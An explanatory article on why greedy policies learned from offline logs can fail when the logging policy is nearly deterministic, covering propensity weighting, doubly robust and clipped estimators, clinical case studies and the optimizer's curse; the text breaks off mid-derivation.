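# Why greedy policies learned from offline data can go wrong when the logging policy is nearly deterministic

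## What does learning a policy from logged decisions involve?

Offline policy learning means finding a good rule for making decisions from a record of past decisions and their results, without trying new decisions during learning. For example, a streaming service might use years of recommendations and clicks to improve its recommendations, or a hospital might use its patients' treatment histories to choose better treatments. Offline policy learning is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions to collect reward. It also overlaps heavily with causal inference in statistics, and the two fields often use different names for the same thing. In *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) argue that most real-life reinforcement learning problems are offline because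 experiments in the live environment are often unsafe, illegal or expensive.

When the system that produced the record almost always took the same action in a given situation, the record contains many results for that action and only a handful for each of the others. If the learner (the algorithm that turns the record into a new rule) picks the action with the best average, it can end up with one whose average is high only because of two or three lucky results.

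### Situations, actions and rewards

The simplest version involves one decision at a time, and each decision affects only its immediate result. Researchers call this a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, and often call the actions arms. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe a typical case in which a platform's home page shows each visitor one prominent recommendation. The *situation* $x$ (also called the context) is the visitor together with circumstances such as the time of day. The *action* $a$ is the item on display. The *reward* $r$ is a number that scores the result, here 1 if the visitor streams the item and 0 if not. The mean reward $\mu(x,a)$ is, in this case, the probability that this visitor will stream this item. Nobody knows $\mu$, and most of the work of learning a policy is estimating it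 or a quantity that depends on it.

A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. It may involve chance, so $\pi(a\mid x)$ stands for the probability that the policy chooses $a$ in situation $x$. The *logging policy* $\pi_0$, which many papers call the behaviour policy, is the one that was running while the log built up. The *propensity* of an action is $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, the probability with which the logging policy chose it in that situation. A log is then a list of triples $(x,a,r)$, ideally with the propensity alongside. The *value* of a policy is the reward it would earn on average if somebody put it in charge:

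$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(x,a)\Big].$$

The same word covers a single action, whose value in situation $x$ is $\mu(x,a)$.

*Greedy selection* means using the log to estimate the value of every policy under consideration, then returning the policy with the highest estimate. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, describe this as the standard approach in the policy learning literature. When there is one situation and a few actions, it means averaging the rewards of each action and choosing the action with the highest average, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call the empirical best arm. Greedy selection compares only the point estimates, so an average over two records counts as much as an average over two thousand.

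The usual measure of the result is *suboptimality*, $V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)$, the value of the best available policy minus the value of the one the learner chose. Bandit researchers also call it simple regret. The best available policy is only the best of those the learner considers, so if they are all poor, the learner can have zero suboptimality and still choose a poor policy. Cumulative regret, common in online learning, adds up losses over the whole period of learning, whereas suboptimality measures only the final choice and ignores losses incurred while the data were collected.

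Many problems involve more than one step, and a decision now changes the situations that come later. The standard model for these problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state $s$, the policy picks an action $a$, a reward $r$ follows, and the next state $s'$ comes from a probability distribution that depends only on $s$ and $a$. The log consists of tuples $(s,a,r,s')$, and the value of a policy is its expected total reward over the sequence. Yin and colleagues add up rewards over a fixed number of steps $H$, while Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, discount the reward at step $t$ by a factor $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1, so that later rewards count for less. A contextual bandit is the case $H=1$. The other definitions still apply with "state" in place of "situation", though a new policy may now lead to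 states that the old one seldom reached.

### A running example

For example, a log might hold 1,000 records of a single situation with two actions, A and B. The logging policy chose A with probability 0.998 and B with probability 0.002, independently each time, so the log would contain about 998 results for A and two for B. Rewards are 0 or 1, and the true mean reward is 0.55 for A and 0.40 for B.

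The learner is given the actions, the rewards and the propensities, but not the true means. Its suboptimality is zero if it settles on A and 0.15 if it settles on B. The logging policy itself has value $0.998\times0.55+0.002\times0.40=0.5497$, which is 0.0003 below the best possible. A learned policy can therefore improve on the logging policy by at most 0.0003, but can do worse by as much as 0.1497. This example makes the neglected action the worse one. In another log it could be the better one, and there is no way to determine in advance which kind of log the learner has.

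### Why each record covers only one action

In causal inference, each situation has one *potential outcome* per action, the reward that would follow if the system took that action. The basic limitation is that the log records only the outcome of the action the system took. In an example from *Debiased Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendation Systems* (2020), a news site's log records which article the site displayed and whether the user read it, but not how the same user would have reacted to a different article. *Clinical decision making under uncertainty* describes the same gap in medicine, where the data include the outcome of the treatment the clinician chose but the effects of the alternatives remain unknown.

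This differs from supervised learning, in which every example comes with the right answer. Jiang and Xie compare the two. Suppose someone wants to train a classifier to detect cats and has $n$ correctly labelled photographs. Each label can be used to check any classifier, including one that nobody has written yet, so all $n$ photographs count towards the error rate of every candidate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, puts the measured error rate of any one candidate within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of its true error rate with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 1,000 photographs and $\delta=0.05$, this margin is about 0.043.

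A thousand logged decisions don't stretch that far. In the running example 998 of them bear on A and two on B, and more results for A do nothing for the estimate of B. (A learner can assume that similar actions earn similar rewards and so borrow information across them, but then the estimate is only as good as the assumption.)

Online learning has the same one-sided feedback, but the learner can recover from errors because it sees the result of each action and updates its estimates before acting again. Suppose B happened to succeed on its first two trials, so its estimate is 1. An online learner will keep choosing B, and because B's rewards average 0.40, the estimate for B will fall until A's is higher again. Underestimates are harder to correct because a low estimate keeps the learner from choosing the action, which is partly why online algorithms explore deliberately.

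Offline learning has no such loop. Chen and colleagues contrast three ways of getting data: a simulator that lets the learner sample any action, online interaction, and a fixed historical dataset. A learner with only two trials of B could draw 500 more from a simulator, but with a fixed dataset it has only those two. An overestimate carries over into the new policy, and the first corrective evidence arrives after deployment, when rewards are lower than expected.

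### Where nearly deterministic logs come from

A logging policy is *nearly deterministic* if, in each situation, it gives one action a probability close to 1 and the others small but positive probabilities. Ordinary engineering produces probabilities like the 0.998 in the running example.

Recommender and advertising systems try to show people things they will respond to, and choosing items at random tends to get fewer responses. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) note in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* that large industrial systems often deploy fully deterministic policies, because randomizing over a very large set of actions is inefficient and risky. Such a system scores the candidates and, in any given situation, serves only the top one until the scores change.

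Operators who want usable data add a little randomness. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes the usual architecture. A default policy, usually one the operator knows to be fairly good, runs most of the time, and an exploration branch occasionally overrides it. The system logs what happened, and a separate process trains new policies on the log. The simplest exploration rule is epsilon-greedy, which picks an action uniformly at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise follows the default. With $K$ actions, the default choice has propensity $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K$ and each other action has propensity $\varepsilon/K$. The running example corresponds to two actions and $\varepsilon=0.004$.

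Pinterest's system for choosing among variants of an advertisement, described in *PinDCO* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), serves the top-scoring variant with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and splits $\varepsilon$ equally among the other $n-1$. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, report a common rule of thumb in industry: if the logging policy has to perform at least 95% as well as the production policy, the production policy gets 95% of the traffic and the remaining 5% is spread over all the actions. With a hundred actions and a deterministic production policy, each alternative then has a propensity of 0.0005. Propensities can be small even at a higher exploration rate. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019), which discusses epsilon-greedy exploration on top of a rule-based system, gives an illustration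 with 20 actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, where each action the rules didn't choose has a propensity of 0.005.

Other systems explore a lot at the start and then stop. Che and McInerney (2025) report in *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* that production recommenders commonly use either epsilon-greedy or explore-then-commit, which assigns items at random to a fixed number of users and then sets the exploration rate to zero. Adaptive bandit algorithms reduce exploration gradually as they move traffic towards the actions that have performed well so far. Zhu and Kveton observe that this leaves few records for estimating the value of poor performers. Jin and colleagues distinguish such *adaptively collected* data from *batched* data, which come from one fixed policy. In adaptively collected data, the propensities depend on earlier rewards, so the records are not independent, and the propensities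 of some actions can shrink towards zero as the log grows.

Human experts produce lopsided logs even without an algorithm. For example, clinicians who follow a protocol treat similar patients alike. *Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification* (2020) notes that some patients' treatment decisions are so clear that they are nearly deterministic, and that the evidence in such cases is apparently already strong. An action's rarity can therefore be a sign that it is bad, but a learner that uses only average rewards ignores that sign.

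ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark that turns intensive-care records into a Markov decision process, has 713 patient states and 25 possible treatments. Of the 17,825 state-treatment combinations, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, count 2,238 that appear in the records more than 20 times, or about three treatments per state. The other 15,587 are rare, appearing 20 times or fewer. This is less extreme than having one dominant treatment per state, but rare choices still add up over a course of treatment. Under the benchmark's model of clinician behaviour, about 48% of episodes include at least one. Policies learned from such data also choose rare treatments, and Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that they may do so exactly where the data give the least support.

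Clinical logs are also harder to use because they don't include the probability that a doctor would choose each treatment. Software can store these probabilities for its own choices, but analysts have to estimate them for doctors. Doctors may also depart from the usual treatment for reasons missing from the chart, such as a patient looking sicker than their measurements would indicate. Conclusions can then be wrong even with many records. The running example doesn't have this second problem because the choice between A and B was made purely by chance.

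### Small propensities and zero propensities

A propensity of 0.002 and a propensity of exactly zero can produce identical logs, but they are different problems. In causal inference, both concern *positivity*, the requirement that every treatment have a positive probability for every kind of person. Some violations are structural. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke, who are generally ineligible for clot-dissolving drugs under current guidelines. No hospital that follows the guidelines will log such a patient receiving these drugs. This is *missing support*, and it needs its own remedies. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) distinguishes such cases from near violations,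 in which the probability is positive but very small, which in practice reduces precision.

The records alone may not reveal which case applies. *Positivity* (2022) describes a sample that contains no untreated members of a certain group and two populations that could have produced it. In one population, such people cannot exist. In the other, each member of the group had a 0.01 chance of going untreated, and the sample happened to miss those who did. Similarly, the chance that 1,000 records include no B is $0.998^{1000}$, or about 13.5%, and such a log would look as if B had never been possible. Anyone who knows the propensities can tell the two cases apart and predict what more data would add. A log ten times as long would contain about twenty results for B. By contrast, in a toy example from Tanaka and colleagues, a deterministic policy always shows the same ordering of three items, so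 even a billion records would contain no results for the other five orderings.

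## How uncertain is the estimated value of an action the log rarely contains?

The uncertainty depends partly on the estimator. For unbiased estimators, the random error grows as the logging policy becomes less likely to choose the action. Some biased estimators have less random error.

### Plain averages

The simplest estimate of an action's value is the average of its logged rewards. If those rewards have variance $\sigma^2$ and the log holds $N$ records of the action, the average has variance $\sigma^2/N$. A reward of 0 or 1 with mean $\mu$ has variance $\mu(1-\mu)$, which in the running example is 0.24 for B and 0.2475 for A. With two records of B and 998 of A, the standard deviation of the average (the typical size of its random error) is about 0.35 for B and 0.016 for A. B's average can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so it differs from the true value of 0.40 by at least 0.10.

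An action with propensity $e$ appears about $ne$ times in a log of $n$ records, so the variance of its estimated value is roughly $\sigma^2/(ne)$. Halving the propensity therefore doubles the variance, as does halving the log. Estimating B as precisely as this log estimates A would take about 970 records of B, which at a propensity of 0.002 requires a log of about 484,000 decisions.

A small sample can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. Analysts usually estimate $\sigma^2$ from the spread of the observed rewards. If the log contains only two results for B, they are equal with probability 0.52. Their spread is then zero, so the formula gives an estimated error of zero even though the average is off by at least 0.40.

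### Inverse propensity weighting

Plain averages work badly when a log covers thousands of situations, most of which occur once. The *inverse propensity estimator* avoids averaging within each situation. It estimates the value of a whole policy by weighting each logged reward:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,r_i .$$

The record's weight $w_i$ is the probability that the policy would choose the logged action, $\pi(a_i\mid x_i)$, divided by that action's propensity, $\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)$. For the policy "always choose B", records of A have weight 0 and records of B have weight $1/0.002=500$, because each one represents about 500 decisions. In a log of 1,000 records, each rewarded record of B adds $500/1000=0.5$ to the estimate.

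The variance follows from looking at one record. Its contribution $Z$ is $r/e$ with probability $e$ and 0 otherwise. The mean of $Z$ is $e\cdot\mu/e=\mu$, so the estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many possible logs. The mean of $Z^2$ is $e\cdot\mathbb{E}[r^2]/e^2=\mathbb{E}[r^2]/e$. Averaging over $n$ independent records gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}})=\frac1n\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}{e}-\mu^2\right).$$

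For B the variance is $(0.40/0.002-0.16)/1000\approx0.20$, so the standard deviation is about 0.45, which is larger than the true value of 0.40. For A the standard deviation is still 0.016.

The errors are also lopsided. About 45% of such logs contain no rewarded record of B, so the estimate is 0. Another 36% give 0.5, and 19% give 1 or more. About 5% give at least 1.5, which is impossible for a success probability. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023) point out in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* that when rewards cannot be negative, all the extreme values of this estimator are positive. An action the log rarely contains can therefore falsely appear to earn huge rewards. This matters when a learner picks the action with the highest estimate.

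This estimator is noisier than the plain average because it divides by the expected number of B records, which is two, instead of the actual number. If a log happens to contain four, the estimate is about twice too high. Writing $\mathbb{E}[r^2]$ as $\sigma^2+\mu^2$ separates the two sources of noise:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}})=\frac1n\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{e}+\frac{1-e}{e}\,\mu^2\right).$$

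The first term, 0.12 in the running example, comes from the randomness of rewards. The second, 0.08, comes from the randomness of which actions the log contains. Yin and colleagues give the same split for general policies. They also cite the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator when situations and actions are few enough to list. In the running example, this limit is $\sigma^2/(ne)=0.12$. A better unbiased estimator could therefore remove the 0.08, but its standard deviation would still be about 0.35.

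### Many situations

With many situations, each has its own propensity. For a policy that picks one action $\pi(x)$ in each situation, let $e(x)$ be the propensity of that action, $\mu(x)$ its mean reward and $\sigma^2(x)$ the variance of its reward. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, derive a variance that, when the propensities are exact, simplifies to

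$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}})=\frac1n\left(\mathrm{Var}_x[\mu(x)]+\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\sigma^2(x)}{e(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1-e(x)}{e(x)}\,\mu(x)^2\right]\right).$$

The first term reflects which situations happened to turn up. The other two contain averages of $1/e(x)$, which a few tiny propensities can dominate. For example, if there are ten equally common situations, each identical to the running example, and a policy chooses B in one and A in the other nine, the standard deviation with 10,000 records is about 0.045. Nearly all of the variance comes from the one situation where the policy departs from the usual choice. If the policy always chose A, the standard deviation would be 0.005.

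A similar imbalance arises when a system reduces its exploration over time. Suppose B's propensity is 0.02 for the first 500 decisions and 0.002 for the next 500. The log will contain about ten early records of B, each with weight 50, and about one late record with weight 500. The late record counts as much as all ten early ones together.

In an extreme case, Ma, Wang and Narayanaswamy (2019), in *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning*, used a log of 21 million displayed advertisements from the advertising company Criteo to estimate how many clicks a policy of choosing advertisements uniformly at random would get. One part of the data gave 44.7 clicks per 10,000 displays, with a margin of 2.1. Another part gave 52.6, with a much wider margin of 18.7 because of a single record with a weight of 49,000. The narrow margin was misleading because it reflected only the weights in the first part.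 Ma and colleagues concluded that the weights had no finite variance, in which case the usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't apply.

### Predicting rewards instead of weighting them

A learner can instead fit a model $\hat\mu(x,a)$ that predicts the reward of each action in each situation, and average its predictions for the actions the policy would choose. This method, called *reward regression* or the direct method, has no large weights. With a single situation and a separate estimate for each action, it is the same as the plain average.

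Ma and colleagues give an example in which regression is much more accurate than inverse propensity weighting. The logging policy chooses a rare action with probability $\varepsilon$ and a default action otherwise, regardless of the situation. The rare action always earns 1 and the default always earns 0, so a policy that always chooses the rare action has value 1. With $n$ records, the inverse propensity estimate of that value has a mean squared error of $(1/\varepsilon-1)/n$. Regression gives the exact value if the log contains at least one record of the rare action. The log contains none with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and the regression estimate is then off by 1 if it predicts 0 for the rare action.

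With $\varepsilon=0.002$ and 1,000 records, the mean squared errors are about 0.50 for weighting and 0.135 for regression. With 10,000 records, they are 0.05 for weighting and around two in a billion for regression. The gap is this large only because the rewards have no noise, so one record is enough to determine the action's value exactly. In the running example, rewards are noisy, and using the plain average reduces the variance only from about 0.20 to about 0.12.

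Regression has a different weakness when there are many situations: its predictions for rare actions depend on the form of the model. Ma and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, treating each guess at the digit as an action and revealing only whether that guess was right. Policies learned by weighting did better than those learned by regression when the model was too simple to capture the task, and about equally well when it was flexible enough. Two records of an action give a learner little evidence for checking whether its model is flexible enough.

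### Doubly robust estimation

*Doubly robust* estimation combines the two approaches. It starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records only to correct the model's errors:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat\mu(x_i,a)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat\mu(x_i,a_i)\big)\right].$$

In the running example, suppose the model predicts 0.5 for B. The estimate then starts at 0.5, each success adds $0.5\times(1-0.5)=0.25$, and each failure subtracts 0.25. The weight is still 500, but it now multiplies the difference of 0.5 between the reward and the prediction, instead of a reward of 1.

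Let $\Delta(x)$ be the model's error for the action the policy chooses. If the analyst fits the model on separate data and the propensities are exact, the variance formula of Dudík and colleagues keeps the term $\sigma^2(x)/e(x)$ and changes only in the last term, where $\Delta(x)^2$ replaces $\mu(x)^2$. In the running example, a prediction of 0.5 reduces the variance from 0.20 to 0.125, and a perfect prediction reduces it to 0.12, the limit for unbiased estimators. A rough guess therefore achieves almost all of the possible reduction, but even a perfect prediction only lowers the standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.35.

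A bad model can make the estimate more uncertain. If the analyst fitted the model to an earlier log whose only two results for B were lucky, the model would predict 1 instead of 0.40, and the standard deviation would rise to about 0.55. Using the same two records to fit the model and to correct it doesn't help either. In the one-situation case, the corrections cancel and the estimate is the plain average again.

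Dudík and colleagues tested doubly robust estimation on nine public classification datasets, revealing only whether the chosen label was right. Its estimates had smaller errors than inverse propensity estimates, and policies learned from them were better on every dataset. But the simulated logging policy chose uniformly among each dataset's 4 to 26 labels, so no weight exceeded 26. The experiments therefore support the method for well-explored logs but don't test it on nearly deterministic ones. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) finds that the variance of doubly robust estimates depends largely on how closely the evaluated policy matches the logging probabilities. Ma and colleagues are also sceptical of the method, because data seldom include all the major variables that make rewards vary.

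The estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the reward model or the propensities are correct. This helps when analysts have to estimate propensities, since a small absolute error in a tiny propensity is a large relative error. If B's true propensity is 0.002 and the analyst uses 0.001, the inverse propensity estimate averages 0.80 instead of the true 0.40. The doubly robust estimate with a prediction of 0.5 averages 0.30, which is also wrong but much closer.

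### Self-normalization and clipping

A *self-normalized* estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)} .$$

The result is a weighted average of observed rewards, so it can never be 1.5 when rewards are at most 1. In the running example, all records of B have the same weight, so the estimator reduces to the plain average, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 instead of 0.45. But when weights differ, the estimator is biased in small samples. If only one record matches the policy, its weight cancels, and the estimate for the whole policy is that record's reward.

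*Clipping* replaces any weight above a threshold with the threshold. With a threshold of 50, each rewarded record of B adds 0.05 instead of 0.5. The standard deviation falls tenfold to about 0.045, but the expected estimate also falls tenfold, from 0.40 to 0.04. The table shows several thresholds for the running example, and its last column combines random error and bias into one typical error.

| Largest weight allowed | Expected estimate of B | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error |
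|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (no clipping) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 250 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.045 | 0.36 |

Moderate clipping reduces the total error here, but at a threshold of 50 the error is only slightly smaller than the 0.40 from ignoring the data and always estimating 0. The best threshold also depends on B's true value, which the analyst doesn't know.

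Clipping also biases comparisons between actions. A's weight is close to 1, so clipping leaves its estimate at about 0.55. With a threshold of 50, B's expected estimate could not exceed 0.10 even if B succeeded every time. This helps keep the learner from choosing B when B is worse than A, but it also makes the learner likely to miss B when B is better. The direction of the bias depends on how the analyst scores outcomes. If success scored 0 and failure −1, clipping would raise B's estimate towards 0 and make B look better than it is.

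Ma and colleagues propose a way to measure how much weight clipping removes. Unclipped weights average 1 in expectation, so the measure is how far the average clipped weight falls below 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected shortfall is also an upper limit on the size of the bias. In the running example, the expected shortfall is 0.9 and the actual bias is 0.36. Gabbianelli and colleagues study a smoother alternative to clipping that adds a constant to every propensity. Adding 0.018 also reduces B's weight to 50 and has the same effect on its expected estimate.

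### Effective sample size and learned sepsis treatments

The *effective sample size* measures how many records an estimate really depends on. The usual formula, from the statistician Leslie Kish, is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If $k$ records share the same weight and all others have weight 0, the effective sample size is $k$. For the policy "always choose B", it is therefore the number of B records, about 2 out of 1,000. For the ten-situation policy that departs from the usual choice in one situation, it is about 196 out of 10,000.

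In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, which learned from intensive-care records how to dose intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its reported survival gains relied on a self-normalized estimator. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examined how far such estimates should be trusted. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote that paper.

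Gottesman and colleagues used the records of 19,275 patients to learn a policy that chooses among 25 dose combinations every four hours. Each patient's weight is the product of the weights of all the decisions during the stay. Because the policy always picks a single action, a patient has a non-zero weight only if the doctors made every choice the policy would have made. An average of 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test data met this condition. They were also unusual, staying for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. These are counts of patients with non-zero weights, and the effective sample size from Kish's formula can never be larger than that count.

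The estimates were as poor as you would expect from these numbers. On a scale from −100 (death) to +100 (survival), the estimators without self-normalization gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. A self-normalized estimator stayed within the range but ranked never treating anyone above all the other policies. A self-normalized doubly robust estimator favoured the learned policy, but it relied on a model whose own estimates were too high. They were around 50 or higher, a level that implies no deaths, although 21% of the patients died. The data covered 3,855 patients, which was far too few to tell whether the learned policy was good or bad.

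*Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) estimates doctors' propensities from the 100 most similar records. These estimates are multiples of 0.01, so an action with a true propensity of 0.002 usually gets an estimate of zero, and otherwise at least 0.01. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) cap the weights and soften the learned policy, so that it takes its preferred action 90% of the time and imitates the doctors otherwise. Every record that matches the doctors' estimated behaviour then has a positive weight.

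Softening helps less than one would expect from the number of non-zero weights. In the running example, softening "always choose B" in this way gives all 1,000 records a positive weight, but each A record has weight 0.1 and each B record has weight 450. Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of about 2.5. The estimate also now describes the softened policy rather than the one somebody might deploy.

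Effective sample sizes can be much higher if the policy stays close to existing practice. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* makes recommendations only where doctors treat similar patients differently. Its policies have effective sample sizes of 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Earlier attempts on the same data had a few hundred or fewer. The drawback is that it gives no advice where doctors nearly always agree.

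*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated a policy for preventing blood clots after a stroke and found an effective sample size of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients. The largest weight was about $10^{15}$, even though each patient had only two decisions, so at least one of the two estimated propensities must have been below one in 30 million. A registry of this size is too small to establish a frequency that low, so that estimate reflects the fitted model of doctors' behaviour more than what doctors did.

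### Hidden reasons behind rare actions

When doctors choose a treatment they rarely use for reasons that aren't recorded, the records of that treatment are unrepresentative as well as few, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Suppose that in the running example half of the patients are robust and half are frail, and the chart doesn't show which. B works for 60% of robust patients and 20% of frail ones, so its true value is still 0.40. Doctors choose B with probability 0.0036 for robust patients and 0.0004 for frail ones, which averages to 0.002. Nine out of ten records of B then come from robust patients, and B's average reward approaches $0.9\times0.60+0.1\times0.20=0.56$, just above A's 0.55. Weighting by the overall propensity of 0.002 gives the same 0.56.

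This error is a bias, so more data don't remove it. With a million records, there would be about 2,000 results for B, and the standard deviation of its estimate would be about 0.01. The estimate would then look precise but still be too high by 0.16. The selection barely changes A's estimate, because almost everyone gets A and its records are close to a cross-section of all patients. Hidden selection of this kind can distort the estimate for a rare action far more than for a common one.

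The bias can go either way. Gottesman and colleagues attribute the no-treatment policy's good score to selection, since the patients who received no fluids or vasopressors were at lower risk to begin with. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* notes that clinicians rarely withhold treatment from critical patients unless the family decides to stop. Deaths after such decisions would make withholding treatment look worse than it is. Rhee found that stroke patients with an irregular heartbeat had fewer recurrences if they did not receive anticoagulants, which are drugs that prevent clots. Only 527 patients in the comparison went without these drugs, and Rhee's likely explanation is that the treated patients had more severe strokes.

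Recording the probabilities that the decision-maker used can solve the problem even if the reasons stay hidden. In the variation above, weighting robust patients' records by $1/0.0036$ and frail patients' records by $1/0.0004$ brings B's expected estimate back to 0.40. Ma and colleagues use a well-known dataset on kidney stones to illustrate the problem. Open surgery had a higher cure rate than a less invasive procedure for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). But surgeons operated mostly on large stones, which are harder to cure, so surgery's overall cure rate was only 78%, against 83% for the less invasive procedure.

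If the log omits the size of the stone, regression wrongly estimates the success rate of surgery at 78.0%, with a margin of 1.6 percentage points. Ma and colleagues then supposed that the log contained the probability of each treatment given the stone's size. Weighting by those probabilities gave 83.3% with a margin of 5.0 points, and the doubly robust method gave 83.3% with a margin of 2.6 points, both wider than the margin from regression.

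Probabilities estimated from a medical chart don't have this benefit, because they can't reflect anything the chart omits. A biased result can also look convincing. One version of Rhee's analysis estimated that the learned policy outperformed the doctors, with a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. This version fitted a model of future rewards instead of weighting records, so the enormous weights did not cause the result. However, the reward partly measured how ill patients were at the start. After Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's initial condition, the advantage fell by three quarters and the p-value rose to 0.29.

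## Why does choosing the highest estimate favour rarely tried actions?

In the running example, A's average is nearly always close to its true value of 0.55, while B's can be anything from 0 to 1. If B's average is too low, the learner still chooses A, which is the right choice. If it is far too high, the learner switches to B and loses 0.15 in value.

### Where the loss comes from

Jin and colleagues split the suboptimality of the greedy policy $\hat\pi$ into three parts:

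$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)}_{\text{error on the best policy}}+\underbrace{\hat V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimization term}}+\underbrace{\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{error on the chosen policy}}.$$

The equation always holds because the estimates on the right cancel. The best policy is the same whatever the log contains, so with an unbiased estimator the error on it averages zero. This error is small if the log has many records that match the policy. The optimization term is never positive, because the greedy policy has the highest estimate by definition.

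The dangerous error is the one in the chosen policy's estimate. The learner chose this policy because its estimate was high, which can happen because the policy is good or because the estimate is wrong. Choosing the highest estimate therefore favours overestimated policies, so the chosen policy's estimate is biased upward even if each policy's estimate is unbiased before the choice.

For example, suppose A's average is exactly 0.55 and both records of B are successes. The error on the best policy is 0, the optimization term is $0.55-1=-0.45$, and the error on the chosen policy is $1-0.40=0.60$. These add up to 0.15, the loss from choosing B. Over all possible logs, the three parts average about 0, −0.085 and 0.122, for an expected suboptimality of 0.037.

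The usual guarantee for greedy selection controls the error on the chosen policy by controlling every error at once. If all the estimates are within $R$ of the true values, each of the two error terms is at most $R$, so suboptimality is at most $2R$. But $R$ has to cover the worst estimate among all the candidates. In about 17% of logs in the running example, B's average is 1, which is off by 0.60. A margin that covers those logs gives a guarantee of $2R=1.2$, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. One rarely logged candidate is enough to ruin the guarantee, even if the best policy has a thousand records. (Lower confidence bounds avoid this by giving each policy its own margin.)

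### The highest of several unbiased estimates is too high

The upward bias does not depend on the details of the example. Suppose $n$ options have true values $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ and unbiased estimates $\hat\mu_1,\dots,\hat\mu_n$, and let $j$ be the option that is truly best. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate of option $j$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i\hat\mu_i\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_j]=\mu_j=\max_i\mu_i .$$

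The option with the highest estimate has a true value of at most $\mu_j$, so on average its estimate exceeds its own true value by at least as much. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a similar proof that doesn't require the errors to be independent, normally distributed or equally large. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive the same inequality from the fact that the maximum is a convex function. The two sides are equal only if option $j$ always has the highest estimate.

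The size of the excess depends on the noise and the number of options. In the simplest case, all the options have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler calculated in 2006 that the highest estimate is then too high by an average of $0.56\sigma$ with two options, $0.85\sigma$ with three, $1.03\sigma$ with four and $1.54\sigma$ with ten, figures that Ben-Haim reproduces. With 30 options, the excess is about $2\sigma$, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

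A short argument shows why the growth slows down. Write $\varepsilon_i$ for the error of option $i$. For any $t>0$,

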